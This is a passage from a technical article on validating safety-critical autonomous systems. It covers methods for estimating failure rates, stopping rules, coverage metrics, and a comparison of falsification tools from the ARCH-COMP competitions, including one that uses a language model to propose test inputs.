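| East | 0.0093% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model had better coverage in every case, but its efficiency varied widely. From the south, it produced failures about 150,000 times as often as random simulation. From the north, after 90 hours of training, it produced them only six times as often, and the cross-entropy method did better by concentrating on fewer kinds of failure. From the west, the diffusion model missed more than half of the known failures. A tester would not normally know how many were missed, because measuring coverage this way requires a set of known failures that is impractical to collect.

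Both studies generated failures but did not use them to estimate the failure rate, which would require the probability of each sample under the diffusion model. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) comes closer to doing both. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each scenario by an exponential function of a score. For example, the drone's 1-metre shift multiplies the density of each flight by e^(drift − 8). DiffTilt tilts a learned generative model, for cases where the tester has no explicit formula for the scenario probabilities.

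*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for slow simulators with few inputs. The method builds a statistical model of where the system fails. The model is a Gaussian process, as in Bayesian optimisation, but it predicts the probability of failure and needs only a pass or fail result from each run. Every round adds three simulations: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe, and one drawn from the predicted failures. The first two favour likely conditions at the start and gradually spread to unlikely ones.

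This method handles all three tasks at once. The simulations provide actual failures, including the most likely one found, and the tester estimates the failure rate by running the statistical model, which takes little compute, at thousands of points. Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the angle of approach and the distance. They said in 2023 that the method was supporting the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft in the US.

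With two inputs, a grid of 500 by 500 points is enough for the final estimate, but a grid of the same resolution for the drone's 16 gusts would have about 10⁴³ points. The estimate also relies on the statistical model being right where nobody has run the simulator, so it can miss a small, isolated region of failures.

### Stopping when no failure has appeared

If many random runs produce no failure, the tester can work out which failure rates are still plausible. Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality:

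Pr[P_fail ≥ p₀] ≤ 2e^(−2Np₀²)

The survey's rule, which is based on Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 1.84 million runs to rule out a failure rate of 0.001 with 95% confidence. If no run fails, 2,995 runs are enough, because a system with failure rate p₀ has a (1 − p₀)^N chance of N safe runs in a row, and for p₀ = 0.001 this falls below 5% after 2,995 runs. The survey's rule therefore requires about 600 times more testing than necessary. The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for outcomes that vary as much as coin tosses, while rare failures vary very little. The gap widens with stricter targets. For a failure rate of one in a million, the exact calculation requires about 3 million runs and the survey's rule requires 1.84 trillion.

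The survey also writes the bound as a probability that the failure rate is high, which strictly requires a prior belief about the rate. If the tester initially considers all rates equally likely, the Bayesian calculation gives almost the same answer, 2,994 runs. Either way, the runs have to be random draws from the disturbance model, so 3,000 attempts by a search algorithm that find no failure do not support the same conclusion.

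The exact calculation doesn't work for importance sampling, where failures have different weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound for this case. They draw a share α of the runs from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β,

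P_fail ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here Z̄ is the estimated failure rate and V is the variance of the weighted outcomes. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from ordinary simulation. The actual rate was about 1.37%, so the gain was small and failures were not rare.

The bound remains valid even if the proposal misses some failures, but this protection makes it much looser. If the tester draws half of the drone's flights from the shifted proposal and half from the disturbance model, the last term alone is 3.8% after 450 flights, while an ordinary test of 450 flights without a failure gives a bound of 0.7%. A good proposal can therefore give a precise estimate from 450 flights, but the tester can't confirm from those flights that the proposal is good.

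### Measuring coverage

When failures are too rare for this, or there is no disturbance model, the tester can instead measure how well the tests fill the space of possible disturbances. For example, the only disturbance might be a wind speed between 0 and 4 metres per second, tested at 0, 1 and 2.5.

Dispersion is the size of the largest gap, measured as the greatest distance from any possible value to the nearest test. Here it is 1.5, because nothing is near 4. Since one gap determines the result, and finding it is hard in many dimensions, testers often use an average over a grid of n points with spacing δ:

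C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/δ

where dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. For a grid at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the capped distances are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so coverage is 0.6.

Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. The range from 0 to 1 contains two thirds of the tests but only a quarter of the space, so the discrepancy is 0.42 and coverage is 0.58. The regions have to be boxes that start from the same corner, not "all possible subregions" as the survey says, because a region made up of tiny patches around the tests would always give a discrepancy of 1.

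A tester can apply both measures to the states the system reaches instead of the disturbances. Many states may be unreachable, however, so coverage may never get close to 1. Another stopping rule is to end testing when growth, the increase in coverage per additional test, is close to zero. But growth falls when a search is stuck, even if reachable states remain untested.

High coverage does not prove that a system is safe, because a failure region can fit between grid points. A grid fine enough to prevent this is impossible when the space has many dimensions. Coverage also does not measure how often failures happen. If a tester spread the drone's gusts evenly between −3 and 3 metres, about 1% of flights would drift too far to the right, roughly 300 times the real rate.

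### Errors from the simulator and the disturbance model

Every estimate so far assumes that the disturbance model is correct, and small errors in it can matter more than the choice of algorithm. If the drone's gusts had a standard deviation of 1.1 metres instead of 1, it would drift too far to the right 4.4 times as often. If the gusts were slightly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.1 between any two, the rate would be 180 times as high. Running more simulations would make the wrong estimate more precise without revealing either error.

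Real-world data can correct the model, but only if it is detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether a car should intervene for safety. The software can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should, and some records show that it made a mistake but not which kind. The paper finds that assessors who use such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

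Road tests avoid the simulator's errors but require an impractical amount of driving. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce the driving needed and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at one car company. One paper used subset simulation, another name for multilevel splitting, and the practitioners said they were already using similar techniques. Their main difficulty was the number of dimensions in realistic traffic scenarios. Many of their scenarios were recordings of real drives that they could not freely modify, which limits any method that works by changing the disturbances.

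The practitioners also said it was unclear how to set a coverage target or what level was achievable. When five of them rated a list of open questions for importance and urgency, the credibility of simulations scored 4.2 out of 5 and the choice of coverage metrics scored 3.2.

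## Choosing a tool: the survey's comparison and later results

Testers rarely have to write these algorithms from scratch, because researchers and companies have packaged many of them as tools. Corso and colleagues compared nine:

| Tool | Tasks | Technique | Availability in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo | Falsification | Optimisation | Open |
| Breach | Falsification | Optimisation | Open |
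| RRT-Rex | Falsification | Path planning | Closed |
| FalStar | Falsification | Optimisation and reinforcement learning | Open |
| falsify | Falsification | Reinforcement learning | Closed |
| AST Toolbox | Falsification, most likely failure | Reinforcement learning | Open |
| Reactis | Falsification | Proprietary | Commercial |
| TestWeaver | Falsification | Proprietary | Commercial |
| TrustworthySearch API | Falsification, failure probability | Importance sampling | Commercial |

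All nine tools in the table search for failures. Only the AST Toolbox also searches for the most likely failure, and only TrustworthySearch API, which is not an open tool, also estimates how often failures happen.

All the tools connect to MATLAB, and most target models built in Simulink, its graphical modelling environment, which is common in industry. The five academic tools that only do falsification take requirements written in temporal logic, and Corso and colleagues think this may limit the tools' use.

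The AST Toolbox doesn't need a formula. Its user writes three Python functions instead:

- *Initialize* puts the simulator in its starting state.
- *Step* applies the next disturbance and reports either a failure or the distance to one.
- *Terminal* reports whether the run is over.

For the drone, the first function would set the drift to zero, the second would add a gust and return the distance left to the 16-metre limit, and the third would return "true" after the sixteenth gust. The functions can call programs in other languages, so the simulator doesn't have to be in Python. According to *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (Koren, 2021), the toolbox includes Monte Carlo tree search, deep reinforcement learning and Go-Explore, which explores with a tree search and then trains a network on what the search found. Two related toolboxes, AdaptiveStressTesting.jl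 and POMDPStressTesting.jl, do a similar job in Julia.

### What became of the tools

Several of the open tools are the basis for newer ones. S-TaLiRo now has a Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo, and two other tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, build on the original. FalStar's tree search led to ForeSee, which its developers call a "spiritual successor". ForeSee searches over the parts of a temporal-logic formula to handle differences in scale between signals. It runs on top of Breach, and another tool, FlexiFal, uses Breach to calculate robustness.

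The closed tool falsify has no direct successor among the 2026 competitors, but a different team entered CRLFal, which also uses reinforcement learning. The AST Toolbox, RRT-Rex, Reactis, TestWeaver and TrustworthySearch API did not enter the falsification competitions of 2019, 2020, 2025 or 2026, so those results can't be used to compare them with the other tools.

### The 2019 competition

The survey's evidence on which tool works best comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that test or verify cyber-physical systems. In its falsification category, teams try to make the same simulated systems violate the same temporal-logic requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest between S-TaLiRo, Breach, FalStar and falsify. Each tool made 50 attempts at each requirement, with at most 300 simulations per attempt.

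The most successful tool was falsify. It broke four requirements about gear changes and one about a fuel controller in the first simulation of every attempt. No other tool broke the fuel-controller requirement. Corso and colleagues say that falsify needed a single simulation "after training", but Ernst and colleagues say that it adjusts its inputs during the run. It can therefore learn many times within one simulation, so counting whole simulations favours it.

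The reinforcement-learning tool, falsify, did much worse on AT1, which requires a simulated car to stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. When teams could choose the shape of the input signals, falsify found a violation in 17 of 50 attempts, while Breach found one every time, after 11 simulations. Breach begins by trying up to 64 combinations of extreme inputs, and one of these violated the requirement. When the organisers fixed the shape and allowed more changes of throttle and brake, falsify succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts and Breach in none. Breach probably failed because 64 was now a tiny share of the possible combinations.

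Ernst and colleagues did not name a winner. They had not checked the results systematically, and they concluded that many of the requirements were too easy. They also suggested measuring how well random search does, to show whether a sophisticated tool improves on it.

### The 2026 competition

By 2026, the competition had a random baseline and a procedure for checking results. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compared eight tools: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. Each tool had 10 trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams ran their own experiments and submitted the inputs that caused failures. Khandait, a member of the Ψ-TaLiRo team, then checked those inputs with separate software.

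The table gives some of the results for input signals of a fixed shape. Each cell shows the number of successful trials out of 10, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. A dash means no result.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds (AT1) | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds (AT2) | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
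| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after selecting it (AT54) | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds (AT6b) | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Spacing rule for a line of five cars (CC5) | 10 (37) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
| Fuel controller keeps its error below 0.007 at high throttle (AFC33) | 0 | – | 10 (1) | – | 0 |
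| Steam condenser keeps its pressure between 87 and 87.5 (SC) | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Random search did surprisingly well. It broke 15 of 22 requirements in all ten trials, and one requirement took only 1.5 simulations on average. With freely shaped inputs, it took 7.6 simulations to break AT2. It was more reliable on AT6b than Ψ-TaLiRo or ARIsTEO, and ARIsTEO succeeded in only four trials.

But random search never broke AT1, AFC33 or two other requirements. In 15,000 simulations, it found no failure of AT1, so fewer than about 0.02% of the possible inputs break it. The car only just exceeds AT1's limit at full throttle. In the two runs by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues described earlier, the car that exceeded the limit stayed at full throttle throughout, while the one that just missed it eased off before the 20 seconds ended. Random settings will almost never keep the throttle that high for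 that long.

CRLFal was run only on the car's transmission and the line of five cars, but it had the strongest record on them. It found violations of their 16 requirements in 158 of 160 trials, with a limit of 100 simulations instead of 1,500. Its reward at each step measures how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so it gets feedback before a run ends. Reinforcement learning therefore did well in both competitions, although CRLFal needed 13 to 41 simulations to violate the gear-change requirements that falsify had violated in one.

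No tool broke the steam condenser requirement in 2026, but tools had broken it in earlier years. In 2019, S-TaLiRo did so in all 50 attempts with freely shaped inputs, using gradients that a strict black-box tester wouldn't have. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FReaK broke it in all ten attempts. FReaK fits a simpler model to the system and calculates the worst input for that model. It also broke AT1 every time, in about five simulations, but did not take part in 2026.

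### Asking a language model for inputs

GLLMPro uses GPT-5 to generate test inputs. Its prompt contains the requirement, the names and limits of the input signals, and the robustness score of every earlier test. GPT-5 generates up to eight inputs at a time, GLLMPro discards any that are invalid or repeated, and the simulator runs the rest. GLLMPro then adds the new scores to the next prompt.

The model broke AT1 in the first simulation of all ten trials. It had no feedback from the simulator by then, so the success came from the prompt and the model's training. A person who saw the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" would also start with full throttle. ForeSee's ten immediate successes on AFC33 must likewise come from its choice of first input, since its search had no scores yet.

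GLLMPro had more trouble where the names suggest no obvious answer. It needed over three times as many simulations as random search to break the fourth-gear requirement, and it failed three times on the spacing rule, which random search always broke. But it also succeeded in a less obvious case. With fixed-shape inputs, it broke a stricter requirement for a magnet controller in all ten trials, while no other tool did so in more than five. GLLMPro used an August 2025 version of GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, so newer models may well do better.

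Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, which gives the model more information. Each prompt includes the robustness score, the system's outputs over time, and the moment when the run came closest to failing or, if it failed, failed by the most. The tool typically found a violation in the first simulation for six requirements. It needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements.

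It is unclear how well these results would carry over to an engineer's own system. The requirements and models have been public for years, so a language model may have seen them, or discussions of them, during training. Company software may also have signal names that mean nothing to an outsider. A fair test would use unpublished systems and compare meaningful signal names with arbitrary ones.

### Why the results don't give a ranking

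The organisers named no winner in 2026 either, partly because the results have gaps. CRLFal has results for only two of the systems, and GLLMPro has none for the steam condenser. No new results were submitted for Ψ-TaLiRo, so the organisers reused its 2025 results.

Some teams also tuned their tools by hand. ATheNA's developers wrote a separate score for each requirement after "reverse-engineering the model", which a black-box tester can't do. For AT1, their score rewarded high throttle and light braking, but ATheNA failed in all ten trials. FlexiFal's team chose the amount of training data by trial and error. The results don't include the simulations used for this tuning.

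Ten trials are also too few to separate similar tools. A tool that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials could have a true success rate from 44% to 97%, so the difference between ForeSee's eight successes on AT1 and Ψ-TaLiRo's five may be luck. Ψ-TaLiRo was also at a disadvantage because it spread one budget of 1,500 simulations over all the requirements for a system. Choosing the right algorithm within a tool can matter as much as choosing the tool. Part-X, another algorithm in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, found a violation of AT1 in all ten trials, after about 31 simulations on average.

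The averages also need care. Khandait and colleagues say the averages cover only successful trials, which can make an unreliable tool look efficient. For example, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations on one requirement for the five cars but failed in seven of the ten trials. Ψ-TaLiRo's averages, however, seem to include failures. On another requirement, it has one success but a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500, which would be equal if they covered only that trial. If each failed trial counts as 1,500 simulations, Ψ-TaLiRo's five successes on AT1 took about 763 on average, not 1,132.

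The results also do not include computing time. A simulation count leaves out the time a tool spends training a network or waiting for a language model. Corso and colleagues recommended in 2021 that the competition compare running times, and the 2026 organisers still listed this for a future year.

Finally, the competition covers only one of the survey's three tasks. It doesn't include finding the most likely failure, and its closest result to a failure rate is Part-X's estimate of the share of possible inputs that cause a failure. That share counts every input as equally likely, but in real driving some inputs are more likely than others. Some of the estimates are also plainly wrong. For a requirement about second gear, Part-X's 95% upper bound on the share was zero, although Part-X had broken the requirement in all ten trials and random search broke it about once in 74 simulations.

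### The textbook

For the other two tasks, a tester can use the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer and colleagues, which includes code for its algorithms. A free PDF was available in 2025, and booksellers listed the MIT Press edition for release on 10 November 2026.

The book also covers formal methods, which the survey leaves out. The publisher's description on the Penguin Random House site lists reachability analysis, explainability and runtime monitoring. Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could reach. For example, if no gust could move the drone more than 0.9 metres, 16 gusts could move it at most 14.4 metres, which proves that it can't cross the 16-metre limit. The tester needs a model of how gusts move the drone, so this isn't a black-box method. Runtime monitoring checks for problems while the system is in use.

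A 2025 talk at the programming conference JuliaCon, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, applied some of the book's methods to two aircraft on a collision course. It covered finding failures caused by observation errors, estimating the probability of those failures, and calculating which states are reachable when the errors are bounded. The algorithms were written in Julia, but the talk connected them to a neural-network controller written in Python and to a black-box simulator.

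### A checklist for choosing

1. Try random inputs and combinations of extreme inputs first. They are cheap, and they break many requirements.
2. If the simulator returns only a final score, use an optimisation tool such as Ψ-TaLiRo or Breach. ForeSee is a better choice when the requirement combines signals on very different scales.
3. If one simulation takes hours, consider ARIsTEO, which searches a faster approximation and checks any failure on the real simulator.
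4. If the simulator shows its outputs during a run and accepts new inputs as it goes, try reinforcement learning, for example with CRLFal.
5. If the signals have meaningful names, ask a language model for the first few inputs, and switch to another search if the robustness stops falling.
6. To find the most likely failure, build a disturbance model and use the AST Toolbox or one of its Julia relatives.
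7. To estimate a failure rate, use importance sampling or multilevel splitting with the same disturbance model. The success rate of a falsification tool is not a substitute.
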